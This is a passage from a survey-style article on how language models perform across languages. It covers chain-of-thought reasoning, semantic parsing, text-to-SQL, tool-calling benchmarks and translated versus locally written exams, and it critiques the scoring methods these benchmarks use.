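The 32-billion-parameter distilled model copied the error five times as often in Thai and Swahili as in English. Zhao and colleagues think this is because the model relies more on its chain of thought outside English. If they are right, a Thai user who finds a mistake in the last step has probably found the reason for a wrong answer. The result also means that the model corrects its own mistakes less often in Thai than in English.

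A model that ignores the false number may still be faithful, because it may have recalculated the answer from the correct earlier steps. The Qwen model in the last row hardly ever copied the error. Zhao and colleagues suspect that models of its family had seen MGSM in training and remembered the answers. Removing the last third of the chain usually harmed the distilled models less than the false number did, which suggests that they can often finish a calculation without writing it out.

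### Why does English help?

Some of a model's calculation never appears in its text. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, cut off chains of thought at various points and made the model answer immediately. On MGSM, a distilled R1 with 32 billion parameters solved about 20% of the problems in languages such as English, French and Chinese before it had written any reasoning. To measure how much a model works out before it writes the answer, they use the score

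$$LRS=\int_0^1 a(r)\,\bigl(1-g(r)\bigr)\,dr$$

Here *r* is the share of the chain that the model may use, *a*(*r*) is its accuracy at that point, and *g*(*r*) is the share of its correct answers for which the chain already contains the answer. The score was 0.53 in English and 0.30 in Swahili and Telugu. Liu and colleagues conclude that hidden reasoning is weaker in low-resource languages.

Much of that difference, however, reflects lower accuracy. Without the factor 1 − *g*(*r*), the figures are 0.75 in English and 0.38 in Swahili, so the text did not yet contain the answer for 71% of the correct English answers and 79% of the Swahili ones, averaged over the cut-off points. When the model can solve a problem in Swahili, it seems to reach the answer before writing it about as often as in English. On the AIME problems, the score was at most 0.06 in any language, so hidden reasoning can't replace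 written steps on hard problems.

Liu and colleagues also tracked, layer by layer, when the correct answer became probable in the model's internal states. The pattern was similar across languages and resembled the one for English, especially in high-resource languages and on problems the model solved. This supports the idea that models do much of their work in a form close to English, though the similarity alone doesn't prove it. If so, writing the steps in English would suit them better.

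Difficulty understanding the question is another cause. *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* describes three stages at which a model can fail: reading the question, reasoning in its preferred language and writing the answer. Lim, Song and colleagues (2026) provide evidence on the first stage in *Which Language Should a Skeleton Speak?* They gave Qwen2.5 models either the original question or an English translation, and required the solution in the original language. On Swahili MGSM problems, translating the question raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 16.0% to 63.1% and the 72-billion-parameter model's from 68.0% to 85.5%. Translation made little difference for Chinese, Spanish or Thai. These scores count only solutions in the required language, so they leave out some failures, but the smaller model could evidently write correct Swahili solutions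 to many problems that it could not understand in Swahili.

Lim and colleagues mainly wanted to separate the plan from the solution. The model first wrote a plan of about 120 tokens that described the structure of the problem without solving it, then wrote the solution. They varied the language of the plan. With an English plan, the smallest model's Swahili score rose from 16.0% to 22.9%. When the question was also in English, the score rose from 63.1% to 71.7%. Averaged over five languages, the English plan raised the 7-billion-parameter model's MGSM score by 2.2 points and lowered the largest model's by 0.2. Few of the gains in single languages remained significant after a correction for multiple comparisons.

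If English reasoning is better, training a model to imitate it in other languages might help. *What Makes Good Multilingual Reasoning?* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2026) tests how far this holds by measuring 16 features of chains of thought, such as the number of steps, the share of self-checks and the similarity to the model's English reasoning on the same problem. For each feature, the paper estimates how the chance of a correct answer changes between one standard deviation below the feature's mean and one above.

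Similarity to the English reasoning chain was correlated with higher accuracy, while the number of steps made almost no difference. The strength of these correlations varied between languages, and some reversed. When models wrote 32 solutions per problem and a single feature was used to pick one, choosing the solution most like the English one worked well but wasn't always best. The correlation doesn't show that similarity to English causes success, because an easy problem may lead to both similar reasoning and a right answer.

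### Attempts to close the difference

A system can try several languages instead of choosing one. In *Best-of-L*, Rajaee, Choenni and colleagues (2025) had models solve each MGSM problem in eight languages and trained a small reward model to pick one solution. They left out Swahili, Telugu and Bengali because the models did poorly in them.

| Model | One English solution | One solution, average of 8 languages | Best of 8 in the same language, average | Best of 8 languages |
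|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya Expanse 8B | 79.6 | 63.4 | 73.3 | 83.2 |
| Ministral 8B | 82.0 | 65.1 | 76.4 | 87.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.2 | 72.2 | 81.3 | 92.4 |

Choosing among solutions in eight languages was more accurate than writing a single English solution or, on average, choosing among eight solutions in the same language, but it did not beat choosing among eight English solutions. Adding other languages to English helped only when the model was limited to a few solutions. The method raises accuracy for speakers of other languages, but they may not be able to read the reasoning, since the chosen solution may be in any of the eight languages.

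*Learn Globally, Speak Locally* used reinforcement learning instead. Its method, M2A, rewards a model for reasoning in the language of the question and for staying close in meaning to a reference solution, both overall and sentence by sentence. The starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, already reasoned in the language of the question 99% of the time on MGSM.

| Training | English school maths (GSM8K), accuracy | MGSM, reasoning in the right language | MGSM, joint accuracy |
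|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2 | 99.0 | 58.1 |
| 1,000 English solutions | 87.2 | 31.0 | 21.9 |
| The same solutions, translated | 84.3 | 99.7 | 45.0 |
| M2A | 87.3 | 97.8 | 58.1 |

Training on English solutions improved the model's maths in English but made it switch to English on questions in other languages. M2A kept the improvement in English and avoided the switch. However, it did not raise joint accuracy on MGSM above the starting point, so speakers of the other languages saw no gain on that benchmark.

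In *GRPO Beyond English*, rewarding English reasoning generally led to higher accuracy than rewarding native reasoning, though the average difference was modest. Both rewards controlled the language well, with 90.7% of outputs in English under the English reward and 94.9% in the training language under the native reward. Native reasoning carried over poorly to new languages. On questions in unfamiliar languages, models rewarded for reasoning in a single language used that language for 51% of their reasoning and the language of the question for only 35%.

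Mofakhami and colleagues at Cohere addressed this by mixing three kinds of training data from the start: English reasoning, a small amount of reasoning translated into 44 other languages (usually at most 5,000 examples per language), and ordinary questions and answers without reasoning in 67 languages. Their model, Tiny Aya L2-Thinker, has 3.35 billion parameters. They compared it with a twin trained on the same data, except that all the reasoning was in English. The table gives averages over the non-English languages.

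| Test | Twin, English reasoning | L2-Thinker, native reasoning | L2-Thinker, share of native reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyMath, without the Low level | 18.6 | 11.1 | 94.9 |
| Free writing (MIST-OEG) | 85.3 | 85.8 | 95.2 |
| Following instructions (Marco-Bench-MIF) | 52.8 | 50.7 | 96.8 |
| Everyday physical sense (GlobalPIQA) | 72.3 | 70.7 | 98.3 |
| Cultural reasoning (Macaron-MCQ) | 42.6 | 39.8 | 93.8 |

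On an extended MGSM, the loss was also at most 3 points. Comparing the twins isolates the effect of the reasoning language better than comparing unrelated models does. On the cultural questions, the twin that reasoned in English did slightly better, which counts against one of the arguments for native reasoning.

In a smaller experiment, increasing the share of ordinary questions and answers in the training data from none to 10% raised native reasoning on MGSM from 46% to 89% in languages for which the model had seen no reasoning examples. Accuracy in those languages rose from 49% to 67%. When the share of ordinary questions and answers exceeded about 30%, the model began to skip reasoning.

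### The cost in late 2026

The losses reported in 2026 depend on the model, the method and the task. Tiny Aya L2-Thinker lost little on most tests, but it lost 7.5 points on PolyMath, two fifths of its twin's score. Small models' accuracy therefore still falls sharply on hard maths. Mofakhami and colleagues attribute their models' low PolyMath scores to the lack of a reinforcement-learning stage. Adding one might also reduce the loss.

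*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a model trained to reason in the language of the question. Its score on a Greek test of 5,156 items fell from 80.6% to 73.7% after the training. On a sample of 1,000 items, the loss was only 0.7 points when the best of 15 attempts was counted, so the model can often find the answer when reasoning in Greek, but does so less reliably.

On MGSM-Pro, two larger models lost only 2 to 4 points in four African languages, but losses can be much larger when a forced phrase makes a small model switch language. In *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026), a small Qwen3 model mostly ignored an instruction to switch, and scored 68.0% in French and 67.5% in Korean on one set of maths questions. With the forced phrase, its accuracy fell to 48.4% in French and 24.0% in Korean. On MMATH, the French score didn't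 fall and the Korean score fell by about a point.

Reasoning in the user's language might work better when a model has to read long texts in that language, since it wouldn't have to translate them. *Investigating the Role of Reasoning-Language Alignment in Monolingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tested this with German questions that models answered from German documents. Matching the language of the reasoning to the documents helped, but forced German reasoning still didn't beat the English reasoning that the models used by default. In one example, the English reasoning dropped the umlaut from the river name *Südask*, while the German reasoning kept it.

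On easy problems, the strongest models may no longer lose accuracy by reasoning in the language of the question. *DeepSEA* (2026), a set of tests for Southeast Asian languages, finds that reasoning in English did as well as or better than reasoning in the question's language across the models, especially in low-resource languages. But a frontier model scored nearly the same both ways on MGSM, in high- and low-resource languages alike. Scores could still differ on harder problems.

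## Can models turn requests in many languages into commands a machine can run?

When someone tells a phone "Wake me up by 5 am", the phone has to turn the request into a command its alarm program can carry out, such as [create alarm [time: 5 am]]. Semantic parsing is the task of turning a sentence into a formal structure like this, such as a command for a digital assistant, a database query or a line of code. The model has to write the whole structure, so the task is generative, but a program can check the result, as it can with a maths answer.

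A command combines labels, such as "create alarm", with details, such as a time or a name. The labels are the same in every language, like the numerical answer to a maths problem, but the details usually come from the user's own words. A model can therefore understand a Thai request perfectly and still fail because it doesn't know the labels or translates a detail it should have copied.

### How MTOP writes down a request

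*MTOP* (Li, Arora and colleagues, 2020) contains about 104,000 requests to a digital assistant in English, German, French, Spanish, Hindi and Thai. The requests cover 11 domains, such as alarms, music and recipes. The command for each request uses labels from 117 intents (what the user wants) and 78 slots (the details). The full task is to write the whole command, but Winata and colleagues used only the intents.

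Crowd workers wrote the English requests. Two annotators labelled each one, and a third settled disagreements. Professional translators then translated each request and, separately, the text of each slot. In "call my mom", for example, they had to translate "mom" the same way both times. The team put the translated slots into the structure of the English command, so nobody had to write Hindi or Thai commands from scratch. Reviewers rated 83% of the results as good, and the team removed the low-quality ones. Li and colleagues acknowledge that some translations use words people wouldn't use in speech.

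To explain the format, they use a request that mentions messaging Mike. Its German translation has other words between "message" and "Mike". An invented request shows the same difficulty:

- "Remind me to message Mike tonight."
- "Erinnere mich daran, Mike heute Abend eine Nachricht zu schicken."

MTOP offers two forms. The flat form has one intent and a list of slots. Here the intent is to create a reminder, and the slots are the person to remind ("me"), the thing to do ("message Mike") and the time ("tonight"). To the phone, "message Mike" is only a piece of text. In the nested form, the thing to do is a command of its own, so the phone could also prepare the message. With the labels in plain words, the nested commands are:

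```
[create reminder [person: me]   [to do: [send message [recipient: Mike]]] [time: tonight]]
[create reminder [person: mich] [to do: [send message [recipient: Mike]]] [time: heute Abend]]
```

An older nested format, called TOP, kept every word of the request in its original order, so each pair of brackets had to enclose consecutive words. This works in English, where the words "message Mike" are next to each other. In the German sentence, "heute Abend" ("tonight") comes between "Mike" and the words for sending a message, so brackets around the task would also include the time of the reminder. Li and colleagues dropped the words outside the innermost slots. They call the result "decoupled" because its structure no longer depends on word order. The German command then has the same shape as the English one, which allowed the team to reuse the English structures.

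A model can produce the flat form by choosing an intent and labelling each word, but it has to write the nested form piece by piece. At each step, the models in the MTOP paper either pick a label from the list or copy a word from the request. The probability of the next piece is

$$p=w\,g+(1-w)\,c$$

where *g* is its probability as a label, *c* is its probability as a copied word, and *w* is a weight between 0 and 1 that the model sets anew at each step. Copying lets a model handle a name that it has never seen before.

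### What exact match counts as wrong

The usual score is exact match, which counts an output as right only if it equals the reference token for token. In one example from *Bootstrapping Multilingual Semantic Parsers using Large Language Models* (Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, 2022), the request was "Play Justin Timberlake's newest single", and the model wrote a command to play music of the type "single" but left out the artist. The intent and one of the two slots were right, but the command scores zero. That is fair, because the phone would play the wrong song.

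This strictness lowers scores more on longer commands. If a model gets each part of a five-part command right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it gets the whole command right only 77% of the time. Li and colleagues also tested a model on Turkish questions about flights after training it only on English ones. It found the right intent for 78.0% of the questions and scored 51.8 on slot F1, which gives partial credit, but its exact match was only 15.7%. A reader who saw just one of these scores could overestimate or underestimate the model.

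Exact match also rejects commands that would work. "How is the rainfall today?" needs a weather command with two slots, "rainfall" and "today". If a model puts "today" first, the phone does the same thing, but the command no longer matches the reference. Awasthi and colleagues therefore ignored slot order when scoring, so their results aren't strictly comparable with earlier ones.

They also sorted their own model's remaining errors. The most common type, 41.1% of the total, was a command with the right structure but a slightly different slot value, such as "for 5 pm" where the reference has "5 pm". They read 300 of these and judged that another annotator might not call about half of them errors. If so, about a fifth of all the errors were harmless.

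### What fine-tuned models scored

Li and colleagues fine-tuned several models on MTOP. The table shows exact-match scores on the nested form for XLM-R, an encoder to which they added a small decoder so that it could generate output.

| Training requests | English | Spanish | German | Hindi | Average of the five languages other than English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the test language | 83.9 | 76.9 | 71.2 | 70.2 | 72.8 |
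| All six languages | 83.6 | 79.8 | 74.0 | 74.0 | 75.8 |
| Only English | – | 50.3 | 42.3 | 30.9 | 38.8 |

On nested commands, the best average score of any model in the study was 75.8%, about 8 points below English. Training only on English requests lowered the average by another 37 points, even though the labels are the same in every language and the model had already been trained on a great deal of Spanish and German text. On the flat form, training only on English lowered the best average by about 20 points, from 80.0% to 59.5%. Scores evidently fell more in transfer to a new language when the model had to write a nested command, although the flat and nested models also differed in design.

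The CRISS model scored zero in Thai after English training because its pre-training had included no Thai. Adding machine-translated requests to the training data improved results, raising XLM-R's average on the flat form from 59.5% to 65.3%.

All these figures date from 2020. MTOP results for models from 2025 and 2026 are hard to find because researchers now mostly test this ability through tool calling.

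### Eight exemplars and 195 labels

Large language models that had to learn the task from the prompt did far worse on MTOP than a fine-tuned model. *XSEMPLR* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) combined nine semantic parsing datasets, including part of MTOP, into a benchmark with 22 languages and eight formal notations. It compared the fine-tuned encoder-decoder mT5 with Codex and BLOOM, which each received eight examples in the prompt. Codex is an OpenAI model trained on computer code, and BLOOM is an open model with 176 billion parameters trained on 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. The table gives exact match on MTOP, averaged over its languages.

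| Model | What it learned the task from | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| mT5 | about 5,400 requests in the test language | 81.83 |
| mT5 | a tenth of those requests | 61.90 |
| mT5 | English requests only | 50.18 |
| Codex | 8 exemplars in the test language | 10.08 |
| Codex | 8 English exemplars | 14.08 |
| BLOOM | 8 exemplars in the test language | 5.16 |
| BLOOM | 8 English exemplars | 1.67 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that large multilingual models are still inadequate for semantic parsing across languages. This is right for prompts with eight examples in 2023, but it is much weaker evidence about how well the models understood the languages.

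MTOP has 117 intents and 78 slots, and a prompt with eight example requests can show only a small part of them. If each example has a different intent and all intents are equally common, the prompt includes the intent of a test request about 7% of the time. Otherwise the model has to guess the exact name, such as IN:GET_WEATHER, and a sensible guess like IN:SHOW_WEATHER scores zero. A Hindi speaker who had read only eight of the commands would fail too. Awasthi and colleagues needed roughly 250 requests to show every intent and slot at least once.

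Other results in the XSemPLR paper fit this explanation. Codex beat the fully trained mT5 on only one of the nine datasets, by 13.87 to 10.29, and the target output there is Python code, which Codex had been trained on extensively. On MTOP, Codex did slightly better with English exemplars than with exemplars in the language of the request, which would be surprising if its main difficulty were understanding the request. And mT5 reached 61.90% when trained on about 540 requests, enough to include most of the labels.

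The published average for Codex doesn't separate English from the other languages. If Codex also scored about 10% on English requests, language would be unlikely to be the cause of the low score. A fairer test would list all the labels in the prompt with a short description of each. The same objection applies to Flan-PaLM's 0.1% on the commands in XTREME-UP, where the model had only five examples.

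### A large model as translator

Awasthi and colleagues gave Google's PaLM an English request together with its command and had it write both in another language. PaLM could copy the labels from the English command instead of recalling them, so it only had to translate the request and the slot values consistently.

For each language, the team used about 250 human-translated requests that together covered every label. The prompt for each new request included some of these from the same domain, with those that shared its intent placed last. PaLM wrote eight different translations of each request, and a program discarded any in which a slot value in the command didn't appear word for word in the translated request. A pair was useless for training if, for example, "next week" was worded differently in the request and the command. The team then fine-tuned a version of mT5 with 1.2 billion parameters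 on the remaining translations and the English data.

The table compares the result with those from other sources of training data, using exact match, ignoring slot order. MASSIVE, an Amazon dataset similar to MTOP, covers 50 languages besides English.

| Training data added to the English requests | MTOP, average of 5 languages | MASSIVE, average of 50 languages |
|---|---|---|
| A few hundred human translations per language | 61.5 | 55.9 |
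| Output of a translation service, with slots filled in by a separate model | 70.3 | 61.0 |
| PaLM's translations | 73.9 | 63.2 |
| Human translations of all the requests | 79.5 | 67.7 |

On MTOP, PaLM's translations closed about two fifths of the gap between the translation service and full human translation, with less than a thirtieth of the human work. The gains were largest in Hindi (63.0 to 72.3) and Thai (60.8 to 68.0), while German's score fell by a point. On MASSIVE, PaLM's data did better in 41 of the 50 languages.

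The size of the translating model mattered a great deal. Data from the 8-billion-parameter PaLM gave an average of 62.0 on MTOP, hardly better than using the 250 human translations directly. The program that removed inconsistent translations added 2.5 points. The largest PaLM could write usable Hindi and Thai commands when given the labels, so Codex's 10% in the XSemPLR test is probably due more to missing labels than to poor knowledge of the languages, though Codex and PaLM are different models.

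### Database queries

Companies keep much of their data in databases, which programs query in a language called SQL. Someone who doesn't know SQL could ask a question in Vietnamese and have a model write the query. In *MultiSpider*, Dou, Gao and colleagues (2022) tested this in seven languages and found that accuracy was 6.1 points lower outside English.

Two SQL queries can look different and return the same data, so exact match is a poor fit. A better score, execution accuracy, runs the model's query and the reference on the database and compares the results. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Text-to-SQL*, report both for a system of three cooperating programs built on OpenAI's o1. One picks the relevant part of the database, another breaks up the question and writes a query, and the last runs the query and repairs it. These are its scores on the first MultiSpider:

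| Language | Exact match | Execution accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| English | 74.46 | 94.95 |
| Chinese | 50.18 | 84.46 |
| Japanese | 43.4 | 83.45 |

The gap between English and Japanese is 31 points by exact match but 11.5 by execution accuracy. Nearly two thirds of the exact-match gap comes from queries that returned the correct result but didn't match the reference.

Pham and colleagues also built MultiSpider 2.0, which has 632 questions in each of eight languages, covering 200 large databases from real companies and public services. Fourteen professional translators translated the questions, and the team also translated the table and column names. On its own, o1 scored between 4.4% (in English) and 5.8% on this test across the eight languages, compared with 78% to 80% on the older test.

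They describe these results as revealing a "substantial multilingual gap". The figures for o1 don't support that, because they show that the queries were too hard in any language. A gap appears in systems that combined GPT-4o with specialised prompts, which scored 12% to 13% in English and 8% to 11% in Chinese. But with 632 questions, each of these scores has a margin of error of 2 to 3 points. All the models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the scores don't show what the strongest models of late 2026 can do with such databases.

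### From commands to tools

Tool calling is the current form of semantic parsing. A tool is a function the model can use, such as one that searches for flights or sends a message. The prompt gives each tool's name, purpose and arguments (the details it needs, like slots in MTOP). The model writes a call, a program runs it, and the result goes back to the model, which may then make another call. A model that works through a task this way is called an agent. Because the prompt lists all the tools, the model doesn't have to guess labels, so a low score is better evidence that it has real difficulty with the task.

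The most widely used test in English is the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. Its scoring program parses each call into a tree and compares the function, the argument names and the values with the reference, so spacing and the order of arguments don't matter.

*MASSIVE-Agents* (Kulkarni, Mazzia and colleagues, 2025) cleaned the MASSIVE requests and converted them to this format, with about 900 requests in each of 52 languages. The best of 21 models got 57% right in English, 34% on average across languages and 6.8% in Amharic. The gap between languages is very large, but 57% is also suspiciously low for short English requests to a home assistant. The expected arguments come from annotations like MTOP's, so some calls may have been marked wrong for differences such as "for 5 pm" versus "5 pm".

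### Judging a call by its result

A test can avoid that problem by checking what the calls achieved. In *Ticket-Bench* (Almeida, Laitz and colleagues, 2025), a model buys football tickets for a user. Its five tools look up the user's profile, list games, show old league tables, find the weekday of a date and buy a ticket. A typical request is for the cheapest game in a certain city against a team that scored more than 20 goals in a given year. A program then checks whether the model booked exactly the right games. For 15% of the requests, no game fits and the model must buy nothing.

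The test has 170 requests in each of six languages. The team translated the request templates and the descriptions of the tools by hand, and used each country's own league, cities and common names, so an Italian user asks about Serie A. Every model tried each request three times. If it succeeded *c*ᵢ times on request *i*, its score over *N* requests is

$$\text{pass}^3=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\frac{c_i}{3}\right)^3$$

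A request that succeeds twice out of three times adds only 0.30, so the score rewards reliability.

| Model | English | French | German | Italian | Portuguese | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
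| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.55 |

GPT-5 has almost no gap between English and the other languages. Google's two models score about half as high in Italian as in English, and Qwen3 32B does better in every other language than in English. The Italian version of the test can't be broken, since GPT-5 did as well on it as on the English one. Gemini 2.5 Pro reads Italian well and was nearly perfect on the corrected MGSM, so something more specific must have gone wrong, but the cause isn't clear from the scores.

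The cube in the formula also widens the gaps. If Gemini 2.5 Pro had the same chance of success on every request, scores of 0.85 and 0.48 would mean it succeeds about 93% and 70% of the time. The gap for a user who asks once would then be 23 points, not 37. It would be 37 only if each request either always succeeded or always failed.

### Arabic requests and English tools

A developer building an assistant for Arabic speakers can write the tool descriptions in Arabic or leave them in English. In *Arabic Prompts with English Tools*, Kubrak, El-Moselhy and colleagues (2026) tested both on five open models. They machine-translated the Berkeley test into Arabic, with a little human checking, and separately varied the language of the general instructions, the user's request and the tool descriptions.

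Accuracy fell by 5% to 10% on average when the request was in Arabic instead of English. In 392 comparisons on the same task, accuracy was higher with the English request in 350, higher with the Arabic request in 10, and tied in the rest. English tool descriptions led to higher accuracy than Arabic ones almost as consistently, by 322 comparisons to 37. The language of the general instructions made much less difference. Accuracy dropped most when the model had to make several calls, and least when it had to decide whether any tool was relevant. In conversations over several turns, accuracy was often under 40% in English and often under 20% in Arabic.

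The models did worse on Arabic requests with Arabic tools than with English ones. Kubrak and colleagues suspect that the models match requests to tools in something close to English, which agrees with findings about hidden reasoning, but the test can't confirm this. Translating the tools also adds another chance of error, and the researchers acknowledge that the tree comparison may reject correct arguments written freely in Arabic.

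*SEATauBench* (2026), a test for Southeast Asian languages, supports the same conclusion with a different design. It keeps some tool descriptions in English and puts others in Thai, Vietnamese, Indonesian and Chinese. On average, the models solved 68% of tasks on one attempt with English descriptions only and 55% with all five languages. Most of the drop came with the first added language, and the scores of GPT-5 mini and Qwen3 235B changed little after that. For now, developers seem to do better by leaving tool descriptions in English.

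### The right tool with the wrong words

Many of the function calls that fail outside English use the right function. For example, a Spanish speaker says "Añade pan sin gluten a mi pedido" ("Add gluten-free bread to my order"), and the model chooses the function that adds an item but fills in "gluten-free bread" in English. If the shop's catalogue is in Spanish, the search finds nothing. In *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language*, an Amazon study published in August 2026, Chauhan, Butler and colleagues call this argument language mismatch.

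Chauhan and colleagues translated the Berkeley test into several languages and scored each tool call in stages. On their Spanish test turns, Qwen2.5-14B chose the right tool 91.5% of the time, wrote the arguments in the right language 52.3% of the time and got the whole call right 32.3% of the time. These figures exaggerate how often models write arguments in the wrong language, because the researchers kept only the 832 turns (16% of the dataset) in which an argument needed translating or a model had already made this mistake.

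Whether the English words are a mistake depends on the system behind the tool. Chauhan and colleagues require the user's language unless the tool's description asks for another. That rule works for a shop with a Spanish catalogue, but a search for "pan sin gluten" would fail in an English one. In their flight-booking example, the desired values are "París" and "mañana" ("tomorrow"), although a real booking system would probably need an airport code and a date. Developers can prevent many of these errors by stating in the tool description which language or format each argument needs.

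Telling the model to preserve the user's language raised the share of fully correct calls slightly, from 32.3% to 36.1%. Fine-tuning on correct Spanish calls raised it to 67.4%, more than reinforcement learning did in the same comparison. But when the tools in training and testing hardly overlapped, fine-tuning raised it only from 22.2% to 26.8%, while reinforcement learning with a comparable amount of training reached 42.7%. The fine-tuned model's English score on MGSM fell from 70.8% to 62.2%, so fine-tuning may have weakened its reasoning.

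Chauhan and colleagues also cleaned their benchmark before these experiments, which raised the share of fully correct calls by 4 to 7 points. The scoring had rejected calls that worded an argument differently but meant the same thing, so the team added a comparison by meaning. Some conversations lacked the results of earlier calls, which the model needed to continue, so the team restored them. They also removed six turns that were too ambiguous to repair. Unlike in MGSM, the translations weren't the problem. The gain from cleaning is almost as large as the loss that Kubrak and colleagues attribute to Arabic requests on a test with the same English source. The two faults could lower English scores as well, though, so correcting them wouldn't necessarily narrow the gap between English and other languages.

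Luo, Kutralingam and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Lost in Execution* (2026), which tests tool calls in Chinese, Hindi and Igbo. Many calls failed even though the model had understood what the user wanted. The researchers tried translating parts of the input, giving explicit instructions, and translating everything before or after the call. Each method reduced some kinds of error, but none consistently raised accuracy to the English level.

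### Training on real tools

Most of these tests use tasks translated from English. Zhang and Zhu (2026), in *Enhancing Tool Calling in LLMs with the International Tool Calling Dataset*, started instead with existing tools from different countries. From nearly 50,000 public web services, they kept 3,571 that were free and responded reliably in weekly checks. GPT-4o wrote the requests, two other models scored them, and 100 paid annotators checked those that passed. The dataset has 17,540 tasks in 29 languages, but 69% of them are in English.

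On the 1,750 test tasks, GPT-4o scored an F1 of 89.0 for choosing tools and 81.6 for filling in their arguments. DeepSeek V3 scored 83.3 and 75.5, and Qwen2.5 7B scored 53.2 and 42.7. These scores are averages over all the languages, so they can't show differences between languages. GPT-4o may have had an advantage because it was one of the three models that wrote the reference answers.

In the more useful experiment for this question, Zhang and Zhu fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder 7B on either the English tasks alone or the whole training set, then tested it only on requests in languages other than English.

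| Training | Choosing tools, F1 | Filling in arguments, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8 | 54.2 |
| English tasks only | 88.3 | 79.6 |
| Tasks in all 29 languages | 93.4 | 88.8 |

Training on English alone produced almost three quarters of the gain in filling in arguments. Much of what the model lacked was evidently the format of the calls, which it could learn in any language. Adding the other languages raised the score by 9 more points, but it also made the training set about 44% larger, and extra English tasks might have produced part of that gain. English training now seems to carry over to other languages much better than in 2020, when XLM-R trained on English requests scored only 38.8% on MTOP, although the two tests score outputs differently.

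### Agents with longer tasks

An agent may need dozens of calls for one task, and a misread word early on can spoil all the later steps. In *OmnilingualGAIA2*, Costa-jussà (2026) tested seven agents, some built on the strongest commercial models, on a translated version of GAIA2 that covers ten languages in five writing systems. GAIA2 tests how well agents plan, search and act with many tools. All seven scored 8.8 to 18.4 points lower outside English, on a measure based on three attempts at each task. Larger models didn't have smaller gaps.

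The losses were concentrated in coordinating tools and were smaller in quantitative reasoning, so a model that has closed the gap between languages on maths problems may still have one in coordinating tools. Linguists examined the failures in languages that don't use the Latin alphabet and attributed them mainly to lost grammatical cues, such as word endings, and to requests that had become more ambiguous.

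Some of that ambiguity may come from the translation. A machine translated the GAIA2 tasks, and experts checked only part of the output. GPT-5 had no gap in five of Ticket-Bench's six languages, but people translated that test, its tasks are shorter, and it covers only European languages with plenty of training text. If bilingual speakers corrected all of the GAIA2 translations and the same agents ran again, the results would show how many of the 8.8 to 18.4 points come from the models rather than the translations.

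## What is known about questions that need knowledge?

A maths problem such as the one about Janet's ducks contains the information needed to solve it. Answering a factual question depends on what the model has already learned, and some facts are well known only to speakers of one language. Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025), in *ECLeKTic*, give the example of Tobias Meister, who usually dubs Brad Pitt into German. He has an article on the German Wikipedia but not on the other eleven Wikipedias they checked.

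When a model fails to answer a Korean question about German cinema, it may never have learned the fact, it may have learned it from German text but be unable to recall it from a Korean question, or it may have misread the Korean. An accuracy score counts all three as the same error, although more text about German cinema would not help a model that reads Korean badly.

Another problem with translated exams is that their questions are tied to the country they were written for. An American history exam translated into Hindi still tests American history, so a model can pass it without knowing anything about India.

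### Exams translated from English

MMLU, the usual source for translated exams, is an English test with about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from mathematics to law. *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024) extends it to 42 languages. Professionals translated or corrected the text in 14 of them. Volunteers corrected part of the test in 11 more, changing an average of 362 questions per language, and another 16 have only Google Translate's output. Most of the text is therefore uncorrected machine translation, which may contain errors, even in languages that had volunteers, such as Amharic and Telugu.

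Two hundred annotators read 2,850 of the exam's questions in English and judged that 28% required knowledge of a culture, a region or an English dialect. The share was 68% in the humanities and about 3% in science and mathematics. Of the questions with a single cultural label, 86.5% concerned Western culture, and of those with a single regional label, 64.5% concerned North America. The questions in one subject, Moral Scenarios, are explicitly about moral standards in the United States.

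Models scored higher on these culturally sensitive questions than on the others. Singh and colleagues attribute this to subject matter, since most of these questions come from the humanities and social sciences, where models do better than in science and medicine. In a smaller version of the test, with 200 questions of each type per language, models did worse on the culturally sensitive ones.

Singh and colleagues also ranked 14 models separately on the culturally sensitive questions and on the rest, and compared both rankings with the one on all 2,850 questions. On average, the culturally sensitive questions produced 5.7 changes of rank per language and the rest produced 3.4. They conclude that translated MMLU distorts rankings, but the comparison is biased towards that result. The other questions make up 72% of the full set, so their ranking could hardly differ much from the overall one.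 The 792 culturally sensitive questions also give noisier scores, with a margin of error of about 3.2 points at 70% accuracy, compared with 2.0 points for the other 2,058.

Accuracy was lowest in low-resource languages. It also varied about twice as much among them as among high-resource languages, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points against 3.2 on the questions that don't depend on culture.

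MMLU-ProX translates a harder successor of MMLU into 28 other languages, with the same 11,829 questions in each. Questions have up to ten options instead of four, which lowers the expected score from random guessing from 25% to about 10%. Scores in low-resource languages such as Swahili are again well below those in English.

### Exams and everyday questions written locally

Some researchers collect questions in the language itself. CMMLU does this for Chinese, with MMLU's format but Chinese subject matter, and similar tests exist for Korean, Arabic, Turkish and Indonesian. INCLUDE covers 44 languages with questions from local exams, though its French and Telugu parts contain many faulty questions. Such tests may be closer to what users care about, since Wu and colleagues found that Chinese users' votes correlated better with CMMLU scores (0.68) than with scores on translated versions of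 MMLU (0.47 and 0.49). But the questions differ from one language to another, so scores can't be compared between languages.

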